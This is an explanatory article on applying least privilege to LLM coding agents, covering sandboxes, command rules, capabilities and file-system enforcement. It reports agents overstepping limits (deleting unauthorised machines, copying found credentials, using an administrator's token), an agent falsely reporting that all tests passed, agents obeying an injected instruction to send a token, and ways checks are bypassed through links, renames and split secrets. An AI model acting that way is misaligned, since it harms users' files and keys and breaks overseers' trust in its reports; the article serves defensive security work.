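# Least privilege for LLM agents: granting access to a project directory, an output folder and the network

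## What an agent can reach on the computer where it runs

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model runs commands and reads and writes files until it finishes a task. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, both work directly on the user's computer. Unless its makers or user restrict it, such an agent has the same access as the person who started it, which usually includes every document, every saved password and the whole internet. Least privilege is an old principle in computer security that a program should have only the permissions its job needs. Applying it to an agent on a personal computer mostly means deciding which folder of material the agent may use, where it may save its results, and which network hosts, if any, it may contact.

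### From a model's text to a running program

A language model only produces text, usually in a data centre far from the user's computer, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness, the program around the model, turns that text into actions. It sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a proposed action, typically a command to run. The harness runs the command on the user's computer, sends the output back to the model, and waits for the next proposal. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) treats this loop of repeated tool calls as the defining feature of an agent.

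Suppose a user keeps a year of sales figures and a few Python scripts in a folder called `~/sales` (`~` stands for the home directory, which holds the user's own files) and asks an agent for a report. The model might propose the command `python summary.py`. The harness passes that line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts Python as a new process. A process is a running program that has its own memory and belongs to a user account. A process started by another process is its child, and Python may start children of its own, such as a program that draws charts. Each child normally inherits its parent's account and environment variables, which are named settings that often include passwords and access keys.

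None of these processes touches the disk or the network directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, does that for them when they make requests through system calls, such as one to open a file, another to delete one, or another to connect to a remote computer. The kernel checks whether the account is allowed to perform the operation. It has no information about why the request was made, so it handles a request to delete a file the same way whether the user typed the command or a model proposed it.

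Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that without further measures Codex can do everything the user can do. Claude Code has a sandbox, a protective boundary that is off until the user turns it on. Even with the sandbox on, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the commands that Claude Code runs can by default read most of the machine, including `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for logging in to other computers, and `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds keys to an Amazon cloud account. The commands also inherit any secrets in the environment variables.

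In October 2025, Claude Code ran a delete command on the computer of a developer named Mike Wolak, starting at the root of the file system, the folder that contains all others. According to the security vendor Adversa AI, the logs show thousands of refusals for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, while every file that belonged to Wolak disappeared. The kernel had correctly enforced the permissions of Wolak's account, which allowed it to delete Wolak's own files but not the system folders. Most people would rather lose the system folders, because they can reinstall an operating system.

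### Mistakes, injected instructions and malicious packages

Access this broad can cause harm if the agent makes a mistake, follows instructions in someone else's text, or runs a malicious program.

On 10 July 2026, a Codex agent doing a cleanup task for the investor Matt Shumer mistakenly began deleting his home directory. The agent was running GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI had released to the public the day before. According to Shumer's account in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (a second agent started by the first) worked out the wrong value for `$HOME`, the environment variable that stores the path of the home directory, and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. This command deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. Most of the files in the home directory were gone by the time Shumer stopped the process.

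OpenAI looked into this and a handful of similar reports. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that the user had usually switched on full access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions. The model then tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory by mistake. One plausible cause is that a harness often starts a new process for each command, so a variable set in one command has its old value again in the next. Sottiaux called it an honest mistake, which seems fair. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI also accepted that this should not happen even without these protections.

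Some mistakes look more like overreach than slips. Two weeks before Shumer's loss, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) described cases from the company's internal use. In one, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. The agent could not find machines with those names, so without asking it picked three others, killed their running processes and removed working copies of code. In another, a user asked the agent only to keep a remote job running. When the job could not read its cloud files, the agent searched hidden folders on the local computer for stored credentials and copied them to the remote machine. OpenAI found such behaviour rare in absolute terms but more frequent than with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Users still complain about newer models, although some complaints are hard to check. An unconfirmed bug report about GPT-6 Sol, lasertiger's *Told to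 reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, puts the damage at more than $10,000.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. For example, the sales data might include a column of customer comments, and one comment might tell any AI system processing the file to send the contents of `~/.ssh` to a certain address. The model receives the comment in the same stream of text as the user's request and may act on it.

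Developers train models to ignore instructions in data, with real success. In the system card's tests of known attacks through search results and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 out of 1 for robustness, compared with 0.423 for GPT-5.1. On attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, it scored 1.000. But known attacks are the easy part, and an agent cannot ignore everything it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation is supposed to change how the agent behaves, because the agent learns to use the tool from it. A page that mentions a related issue may rightly lead the agent to look at that issue too. They compare this to a program that loads outside code while it runs, as a web browser does with nearly every page. Browsers confine that code without first determining whether it is harmful. Some of the 11 real attacks they analyse were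 failures of least privilege, including one that extracted data from Microsoft Copilot and another on the coding tool Cursor.

Agents often install packages, which can contain malicious code. When a script fails because a charting library is missing, for example, the model proposes `pip install` followed by a name. Anyone can publish on the public registry behind that command. A package can run code when a script first uses it, and some packages run code during installation. If the name is one letter off, or an attacker has taken over a genuine project, the malicious code starts as a child process under the user's account, with access to the user's files and keys. A better model may pick bad packages less often, but its behavior makes no difference once the package is running. Wiesen gives this danger as the reason for limiting network access, since malicious code could otherwise send data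 from the machine to the internet.

### Instructions, command rules and sandboxes

A user who wants to prevent all this can tell the model what not to do, restrict which commands the harness will run, or put a boundary around the processes. Products often combine the three, and their settings screens do not always make clear which of them a given setting uses.

An instruction is a sentence in the model's input, for example "do not change anything outside this folder". It takes little effort to write and can express wishes that no operating system could enforce, such as not to contact a customer before Monday, but whether it works depends on the model. Christodorescu and colleagues call any limit that relies on training or instructing a model statistical, because it holds with a probability that varies with the input. If a check refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the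 1% it allows. Even without an attacker, a model can interpret an instruction too loosely, as happened to the user with the three virtual machines, who had said exactly which ones to delete. OpenAI traced much of the misbehaviour in its system card to a tendency to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it.

OpenAI responded to the July deletions in part by revising the developer message (the standing instructions that accompany every request) and steering users toward safer permission settings, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. The revised message may well make the mistake rarer, but only the permission settings limit how much one mistake can delete.

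A command rule applies before a command starts. The harness compares the text of the proposed command with a list, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. OpenAI (2026) describes how the company runs Codex internally and gives the example of a rule that lets any command beginning with `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` or `kubectl logs` run without approval. The tool `kubectl` manages clusters of servers, and the rule's stated purpose is inspection for debugging. The rule is mostly harmless, but it also allows `kubectl get secret -o yaml`, because that command begins with `kubectl get`. If the user's account has permission to read stored passwords, the command prints them in an encoding that anyone can reverse.

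Any rule that checks only a command's name or first few words has this problem, because what a command touches depends mostly on other things. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac by running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders that an agent might have good reason to delete, but `~/` is the user's home directory. A rule that allows `rm` would permit the whole command, while one that forbids it would also block routine cleanup.

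A more careful rule could also check the arguments, but it would still have gaps. A command may contain a variable such as `$HOME`, which the shell expands only after the check. Other programs can also delete files; `find` has an option for it. Interpreters are the most serious gap. The command `python summary.py` doesn't show what is in `summary.py`, which the agent may have just written. A Python script can delete files, read keys and open network connections without the name of any other command appearing, so allowing Python by name allows nearly everything the account can do.

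OpenAI had the same difficulty with the network. In an early Windows version of Codex's protection, Wiesen and colleagues set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and they placed dummy versions of the remote-login programs `ssh` and `scp` where the shell would find them before the real ones. This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but Wiesen called it "advisory" because a process could ignore the variables, call the real program by its full path, or open a connection by itself. The team judged that too risky and switched to firewall rules that Windows enforces, although this made installation more complicated.

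A sandbox is a boundary, enforced from outside a process, that limits the files and network addresses the process can reach. Whether the agent tries to delete a file with `rm`, `find` or a Python script, the result is a request to delete that file, which fails if the file is outside the boundary. Child processes have the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex these limits apply to the version-control program `git`, package managers and test runners when the agent starts them. They therefore also apply to a hostile package that arrives through `pip install`, and a model misled by a prompt injection cannot lift them by proposing a cleverer command.

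According to Wiesen, commands in Codex's default mode can write in the folder where the user started Codex and read files almost anywhere, but have no internet access. If Shumer's agent had been working in that mode in an ordinary project folder, the delete command should have failed on everything outside that folder. It could still have deleted files inside the folder, because the agent could write there. Sottiaux's statement included the words "most commonly", so the missing sandbox may not explain every reported deletion.

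A sandbox also confines only the processes that run inside it. According to Claude Code Docs, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Blocking a folder for shell commands therefore does not block it for the file-reading tool.

### The sales report

The sales report is a convenient test case because the job is small and the access it requires is easy to list. The agent runs the Python scripts in `~/sales` on the data there, and it may read that folder but not change it. It writes a report with charts to `~/sales-report`, where it may create files but not read them. Some sales are in foreign currencies, so it fetches exchange rates from `rates.example.org`, the only host it may contact.

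| Resource | What the job needs | What the user's account allows |
|---|---|---|
| `~/sales` | Read the data, run the scripts | Read, change and delete |
| `~/sales-report` | Write the report and charts | Read, change and delete |
| The user's other files | Nothing | Read, change and delete |
| Network | `rates.example.org` | Any host |
| Saved passwords and keys | None | Any in the user's files or environment variables |

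The job also needs some access that the user is unlikely to think to mention. The scripts cannot run unless the process can read Python and its libraries, which are stored elsewhere on the disk. The harness also has to stay connected to the company that runs the model. Only the harness needs that connection, so `rates.example.org` can remain the only host that the commands it starts can reach. However, the harness sends whatever the commands print to the model over its own connection, including any sales figures.

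## Least privilege and what counts as a privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave least privilege its standard form in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. At the time, many people shared one computer, and the main worry was what they might do to each other's files. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even if nobody is malicious. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because if a file has been overwritten, an auditor has to check only the few programs that could write to it.

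They paired it with the principle that a system should start from no access and add what it allows, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to allow a file that a program needs, the program fails and the user notices at once, whereas forgetting to forbid a file causes no failure and can go unnoticed for years. GPT-5.6's tendency to treat an action as allowed unless someone had prohibited it reverses this principle.

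### Permission and authority

Neither principle defines what a privilege is. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro point out that least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. A permission covers what a program may do directly, such as reading one file. Authority also includes what it can bring about through other programs. In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read `/etc/passwd`, the Unix file that lists user accounts, and to send messages to a program called Bob, which doesn't have permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission, and neither program has broken a rule.

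The sales agent can gain authority in a similar way. It may write only to `~/sales-report`. Suppose it leaves a script there called `refresh.sh`, with a note that running it will update the charts next month. If the user runs it in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox, the script can do anything the user can. The agent's authority has then grown from one folder to the whole account, even though its permissions haven't changed. A spreadsheet with macros could have the same effect.

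How much authority an agent has therefore depends on what other people and programs do with its output, which nobody can predict exactly. Miller and Shapiro settle for a bound. Someone who looks only at the permissions can either reliably rule out that a program could ever affect a given file or conclude that it might. Knowing how the other parties behave can tighten the bound. A user who only opens the charts in an image viewer gives the agent much less authority than one who runs whatever is in the folder.

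### Ambient authority and capabilities

Programs start with so many permissions because of what Miller, Yee and Shapiro call ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. *Capability Myths Demolished* compares it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for anyone allowed through. On Unix, a program asks to open a file by giving the kernel the file's name but no credential, and the kernel decides whether to allow it based on the account the process runs under.

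The kernel decides access by account because the system stores permissions with the files. Each file has a list of who may use it, and these lists would be hard to keep correct if they named processes, which start and stop all day. Accounts are stable, so the lists name accounts. This works well for separating one person's access from another's, but it gives every program a person runs the same access, whether it is a text editor or an agent.

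Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, show an alternative that has been part of Unix all along. They compare two shell commands that both copy one file into another:

```
cp in.txt out.txt
cat < in.txt > out.txt
```

The shell passes `cp` two pieces of text, "in.txt" and "out.txt". The program has to open the files itself, and the user might name any file, so the least authority it can work with is access to all the user's files.

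With `cat`, the symbols `<` and `>` make the shell open both files before it starts the program. The shell then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for the open files. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other without needing either file's name. Apart from its own code, it could do this job with access to only those two files. Both programs run with all the user's access today, but they differ in how much of it an operating system could take away before the copy failed.

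A file descriptor is close to what computer scientists call a capability, a reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a capability as an unforgeable ticket. A file name, which anyone can type, only identifies a file. The right to use the file has to come from elsewhere, usually from the account.

Like `cp`, agents mostly refer to files by name. A model outputs text, so the commands it proposes contain file names, and a script such as `summary.py` also opens its data by name. Users can't easily open the right files in advance because they often don't know which ones the agent will need. Granting a project directory is a compromise. The agent can still refer to files by name, but only names inside that directory will work.

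### The confused deputy

Separating names from access causes its own problem. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so its maintainers gave it a licence to write in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

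One user learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler's licence permitted it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy says the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for which file. Checking for forbidden names would not have helped much, because SYSX held other sensitive files besides BILL and someone would have had to update the check for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

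In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user who is not allowed to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give.

An agent that reads untrusted text is in a similar position. The customer who writes a comment in the sales data has no access to the user's `~/.ssh` folder but can name it in the comment, and the agent may have access to it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) treats this as a confused-deputy problem that arises through text the agent must read to do its job.

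*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where a known user asks for something that only the agent may access. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask a company agent for everyone's salary. Under that definition, the customer comment is a different kind of attack, because the customer is not the agent's user. The narrower definition matters mainly for agents that have more access than their users, which is rare on a personal computer.

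The problem is also harder to fix for an agent than for the compiler. The compiler's code kept the statistics separate from the debugging output and lacked only a way to express the distinction. A model receives the user's request and the customer's comment in one stream of text, and may mix up their purposes even if each file comes with its own capability. Miller, Yee and Shapiro concede that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee it. A program that tries each of its capabilities until one works can still be a confused deputy.

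### The argument for narrow grants

The case for giving an agent less than the user's full access has four premises:

1. Nobody can guarantee that an agent will act as its user intends.
2. An agent can do no more harm than its authority allows.
3. Most tasks need far less than the user's account allows.
4. Users or their tools can find the smaller set of permissions and enforce it at an acceptable cost.

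If all four are true, the user should grant the smaller set. This argument holds even if the model is neither hostile nor often wrong.

### Can a good model simply be told its limits?

One objection to sandboxing an agent is that recent models follow instructions well, so a user can write down the limits instead. Many programmers already do something similar with a rules file, a page of instructions named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that an agent reads when it works in a project.

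In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested one such file. Dhuri preregistered the study, depositing the hypotheses and analysis code in an archive the day before the runs began in October 2026. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI, and the open-source harness OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. To test the file by itself, Dhuri switched off the agents' approval prompts and Codex's own sandbox. Each agent did its tasks with no file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules.

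Dhuri also tested all the agents except Gemini CLI with four temptations. In the first, the proper route to a service refused the request, while an old route marked "do not use" would have completed the task. In the second, the agent's access token (a password for programs) had expired or was for the wrong environment, but a nearby file contained a more powerful token and instructions for a destructive shortcut. The third was a prompt injection that told the agent to send its token to a specified address. In the fourth, a file recommended a made-up package that the task didn't need. For each test, Dhuri added a rule about that temptation to the rules file.

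For the three temptations that involved a network request, Dhuri also built a gate that filtered the agent's requests to a mock service. The gate didn't use a model; it compared each request with a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones.

| Condition | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | What happened to the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file, gate | 45 | 3 | Gate blocked all |
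| Rules file, gate | 45 | 2 | Gate blocked all |
| Neutral file, no gate | 45 | 7 | All reached the service, which itself refused them in 3 runs |

Agents attempted a forbidden action in 5 of the 90 gated runs. All five were OpenCode runs, as were six of the seven such runs without the gate. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in their 60 gated runs, with or without the file.

These numbers can't show whether the rules file works. Dhuri had meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions without the gate, but a mistake in the run script put the gate in front of all of them. Three attempts against two is not a meaningful difference, and 15 runs per temptation in each condition were too few for the registered analysis to be conclusive.

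The best evidence in favour of the file is that OpenCode used the powerful token it had found in all five runs without the file, while no such token reached the service in the five runs with it. But in one of the runs with the file, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, and only the gate stopped them. One used an administrator's token from a backup file, although the rules prohibited using any credential not given for the task. OpenCode had also tried the task's own token, much like the program that tries every key it holds.

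The file also made one agent worse at ordinary programming tasks. Dhuri scored these with tests the agents could not see, and Codex CLI's pass rate fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. One rule required a unique key from the caller for any operation the caller might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeated request wouldn't take effect twice. Codex added this requirement where the task hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent such a key. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when its own tests had passed but fewer than half of the hidden ones had.

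Dhuri grants that this reading of the rule was defensible, and that the rule clashed with another line in the file, which told agents to implement exactly what the task asked. The loss came from 6 of 12 small projects with one run each, and Codex scored 100% with the neutral file. The other three agents had the same rules file, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. These results don't show that rules files generally reduce an agent's performance by a third. A better-written line might have done no harm, but the user has to find the bad line first, and the problem didn't show up with three of the four agents.

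Instructions can have large effects. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which agents chose between following a project's code and following an outdated instruction file. One added sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Dhuri also cites ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

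The objection is correct that a good model will usually stay within limits it has been told about, and often within limits nobody mentioned. But the premise is only that this isn't guaranteed, and 91.4% is consistent with that.

### Harm within the limits

An agent can do no more harm than its authority allows, almost by definition, since authority is everything the agent can bring about. But users set permissions, and a short list of them can give an agent a lot of authority, as `refresh.sh` showed.

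Access that the task needs can also be enough to do harm. The sales agent could put a wrong total in the report, which the user then sends to a bank. It could also leak the sales figures to `rates.example.org`, the one host it may contact, by writing them into the web address it requests. Narrowing an agent's grants can stop it from sending data to a destination outside them. But *DelegateGuard* proves that if a destination is authorised and outsiders can observe what arrives there, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the traffic can prevent a leak. It proposes checking the content as well.

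This happened on a small scale in Dhuri's experiment. The injected instruction was to send the agent's token to an address on the same service that the task required it to use. In 2 of the 15 runs without a gate, the agent sent it. In its final message, OpenCode noted that the step was odd but said it had complied because the target was the configured local service. A host allowlist would have let this request through. Dhuri's gate could block such requests because it checked the path within the service as well as the host.

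Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for the harder goal of letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Limiting access does not achieve confinement, but it greatly reduces the possible damage. A misled sales agent with narrow grants can spoil one report and leak one year of figures, while one with access to the whole account can also delete the home directory and leak the keys to other computers.

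### How much a task needs

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro use Solitaire as an example of a program with too much access. The game only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score to a file the player picks, but it normally runs with enough access to read the player's email and delete every document. An agent's task can require just as little access. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track bugs, to say that the work is done. Within the user's browser session, the agent only needs to open that page and write in the comment box.

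Other tasks need broad access. An agent looking for a lost document may have to read every folder, and one that frees up disk space has to delete things in places the user has forgotten about. Least privilege helps less with these tasks, though the first agent still doesn't need write access and the second may not need the network. The premise is about "most tasks", and it could be false for someone who mainly uses agents to tidy up a computer.

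People give agents more access than they need without noticing, even when the task is narrow. Dhuri's test harness left access keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment variables, though each agent needed at most one. In one run, the agent listed its environment variables and printed all four keys. Dhuri found no sign that any agent used another company's key, and later revoked them all. Since this happened in a study about limits on agents, it probably happens on many people's laptops too.

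The remaining premise is that someone can find and enforce the smaller set without too much burden. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro would have doubted this for ordinary sandboxes. A sandbox with fixed settings requires someone to know a program's needs before it starts, although those needs change as it runs. Adding access bit by bit brings what they call "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". They preferred to let the user's choices grant access, so that picking a file in a window also gives the program that file. A person who asks an agent for a sales report has named only a goal and perhaps a folder, so someone must still work out most of the access the agent needs. Whether anyone can do that well enough depends on exactly what "smallest set" means and how often tight limits make a task fail, and no argument from principle will settle it.

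### Who should narrow the grants

In capability systems, programs themselves do much of the narrowing of access. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adopts a central rule of these systems, that the holder of a capability can derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one. For example, a program that may read and write a folder could start a helper that may only read it. Macaroons, a kind of digital credential, also follow this rule. Any holder can add a condition, which can only restrict what the macaroon allows.

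Letting an agent do the same might seem natural, because it knows more about the task than the user does. It could drop access it doesn't need or give its sub-agents less. The sub-agent that deleted Shumer's files would have done far less damage with access to only one temporary folder.

But the classical approach depends on programs whose code someone can inspect and which narrow a grant the same way every time. An LLM agent doesn't provide that assurance. It may fail to give up access, misjudge what a helper needs, or keep a permission because a customer comment contained an instruction to keep it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) argues that current agent frameworks rely on the model to control authority even though it is the least trustworthy component in the system.

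The rule against deriving a stronger capability still works despite this problem, because the operating system or the harness can enforce it whatever the model proposes. An agent that voluntarily gives up access may fail at its task, but it does no other harm and sometimes prevents some. The user can't count on an agent to do this, so the user, or software that the agent cannot change, has to set the outer limit before the agent reads its first file.

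## Restricting an agent to a project directory

To give an agent access to a directory, a user has to decide which operations to allow, on which files and for which processes. In the sales example, any command the agent runs may read the files in `~/sales` and list the folder's contents, but not create, change, rename or delete anything there.

OpenAI's Codex has three settings for file access. The `read` setting lets commands read files and list folders, `write` also lets them create, change, rename and delete files, and `deny` blocks all of this. The rule with the more specific path takes precedence, so a user can allow access to a folder but deny access to one file in it. Because `write` always includes reading, it doesn't suit an output folder that the agent shouldn't read.

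On Linux and macOS, deleting or renaming a file changes the folder that lists it, not the file itself. If a user marks one file as read-only but leaves its folder writable, the agent can normally still delete the file.

Forbidding an agent to execute files in a project directory restricts it less than it seems to, because the agent can still run scripts through an interpreter. When the agent runs `python summary.py`, the kernel executes Python, and Python reads `summary.py` as data, so a sandbox that forbade executing anything in `~/sales` would still allow the command. The script has the same access as the Python process that runs it.

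### Names and objects

The meaning of "in `~/sales`" is also unclear. On Linux and macOS, a folder is a list of names, and each name points to an inode, an object that holds the file's contents and permissions. Several names can point to the same inode, and a path that starts in one folder can end in another.

| Path | What it might open | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `~/sales/../.ssh/id_ed25519` | A login key | `..` means the folder above |
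| `~/sales/archive` | `~/Documents/contracts` | A symbolic link, a small file that contains another path |
| `~/sales/notes.txt` | The same file as `~/Documents/diary.txt` | A hard link, a second name for one inode |
| `~/sales/shared` | A folder on a company server | A mount, which attaches another disk or server at that path |

A check that only compares the start of the path would accept all four. A better check resolves `..` and any symbolic links, then tests whether the resulting path is inside the project directory. It would reject the first two and accept the mount. There is no right answer for the hard link, because neither name is the original and the file is equally in both folders.

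Even a careful check can be out of date by the time the harness acts on it. Suppose the harness confirms that `~/sales/charts` is an ordinary folder, but another program replaces the folder with a link to `~/.ssh` just before the harness opens a file there. This is an old problem in file security, but an agent makes it worse because it can often run the program that swaps the folder.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many recent exploits against coding agents to checks that approve a name while the action affects a different object. In one case from July 2026, six coding assistants wrote to a project file that was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval prompts showed only the link's name. In another case, Codex CLI allowed `git show` as a harmless read-only command, but an option made it overwrite Git's configuration file. The next routine `git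 diff` ran a program named in the new configuration.

### Opening only the file that was checked

Commey built Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a macOS prototype designed on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent completely. The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell, where it can't read its own workspace, start programs or use the network. It can only send requests to a separate program, the broker, which does these things for it.

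Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a symbolic link to `.env`, a file where programmers often keep passwords.

1. The broker follows the link, finds that the request is for `.env`, and notes the file's inode number.
2. It checks the rules for `.env`, which require a person's approval.
3. It shows the reviewer "read .env" and ties the approval to that file.
4. When the agent repeats the request, the broker follows the link again. If it now leads to a different file, the approval is no longer valid.
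5. The broker opens the file by walking down from the workspace one folder at a time, and stops if it meets a symbolic link.
6. It compares the inode it reached with the one it noted, and returns the contents only if they match.

The broker runs programs in a second sandbox, which it generates from the same rules. These programs have no network access and can't start other programs. The broker doesn't start any program while the workspace contains a hard-linked file, because it can't find the file's other names.

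Commey tested the design with 74 scripted attacks, including reconstructions of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. An attack counted as successful only if it had its intended effect, such as a planted secret arriving at a server. Commey also ran 46 ordinary operations and 7 longer workflows on a small Python project.

| Configuration | Successful attacks (of 74) | Operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
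|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowed tools and a command sandbox | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker without the cell | 12 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a reviewer. The 14 count as contained because nobody approved them in the test. Two other attacks succeeded by sending a secret to a server that the rules allowed, one by encoding the secret and the other by splitting it in two.

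The configuration with the command sandbox resembles the protection in current products but is probably weaker. Commey's version protected no files inside the workspace, while Codex and Claude Code keep some of them read-only. Also, 21 of the configuration's 56 failures came from attacks on the request protocol, attacks on approvals, or attacks by the agent process itself, and it had no defence against any of these.

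Object checks explain only part of ZTAC's result. When Commey removed human approval, 18 more attacks succeeded, and 5 more succeeded when the broker stopped resolving names before applying the rules. But the two safeguards depend on each other, since a reviewer who sees only a request for `config.txt` has little reason to refuse it.

ZTAC is also too restrictive for much programming. It broke workflows that created a Python virtual environment (a private copy of Python for one project), started a child process during a build, or used `git commit -a`. Speed is less of a problem, because the broker adds about 4 milliseconds per request, far less than a model takes to reply.

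Commey found eight flaws while building ZTAC, seven of them mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. In one, the reviewer approved reading a link to a test certificate, a script then pointed the link at `.env`, and the approval still allowed the read. Commey fixed all eight flaws but found new aliases each time the set of attacks grew, so other harnesses that check paths themselves are likely to have the same kind of flaw. The ZTAC prototype hasn't been run with a real agent.

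### How operating systems enforce a folder limit

Codex and Claude Code leave most of the checking to the operating system. Operating system mechanisms represent a folder limit in quite different ways, which affects what each can exclude.

On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap, a small program that builds a private view of the disk for a command. It creates a new mount namespace, which is a separate table of what appears at each path. The view starts empty, and bubblewrap attaches the chosen folders as read-only or writable, then runs the command there. If the view contains `~/sales` but not `~/Documents`, the link at `~/sales/archive` is broken. The hard link still works because its file is in `~/sales`.

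Bubblewrap protects part of a writable folder by attaching that part again as read-only. This is awkward for files that don't exist yet, so Anthropic says Claude Code puts an empty read-only file at the protected path while a command runs and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the empty file stays and can stop Claude Code from saving its settings.

Rules that block files by name pattern can also miss some files. A Codex user can deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, but on Linux and Windows, Codex has to search for matching files before the sandbox starts. Users can limit how deep this search goes, and matching files below that depth stay readable.

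Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access. The process opens a folder, attaches a list of allowed operations to it, and applies the resulting rules to itself before it starts the command. Each rule refers to an open folder rather than a text path, so it is close to a capability. But as Commey points out, Landlock grants access to everything below a folder and can't exclude particular files. Codex uses Landlock only as a fallback where bubblewrap won't run properly, and refuses policies that the fallback can't enforce.

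On macOS, both agents use Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile, which is a text file of rules, and `sandbox-exec` runs the command under it. Whenever the command opens a file, the kernel works out the real path and compares it with the rules. If several rules match, the last one applies. Because rules can contain patterns, a profile can allow access to a folder but block every `.env` file in it, including any created later.

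Seatbelt resolves symbolic links before it checks a path, so they can't get around the rules. A hard link gives a file a second name, which may match no rule, so hard links can still get around them. Renaming a folder can also do this. In an early version of ZTAC, a script wrote a file into a folder called `ci` and then renamed the folder `.github`, where GitHub looks for jobs to run automatically. The profile didn't prevent this because it protected the paths below `.github` but not the name of the folder itself.

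Windows keeps an access list on each file and folder. Codex runs commands under separate accounts that it creates. It also gives each process a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice. According to Wiesen, both the account and at least one identity on a short list in the token must have permission. One of these identities is an artificial one called `sandbox-write`, which Codex adds to the workspace's access list. Commands can therefore write in the workspace but not in most other places.

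The Windows method changes the access lists on the user's real files, which can be slow for a large project. Moving files can also leave them with unexpected permissions, because a file moved to another folder on the same disk normally keeps its old access list.

Wiesen's team built this in part because Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited Codex. Microsoft's MXC sandbox, which comes with Windows 11 from version 24H2, may change that. Unsloth, a tool for training and running models, now uses it. Unsloth's figures for the delay per call are 164 milliseconds for MXC, 110 for Seatbelt and 50 for bubblewrap.

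### What passes to child processes

Each of these mechanisms also covers child processes. When Python starts a charting program, that program runs with the same view of the disk, Landlock rules or Seatbelt profile, or with the same kind of restricted token, and it can't remove these restrictions.

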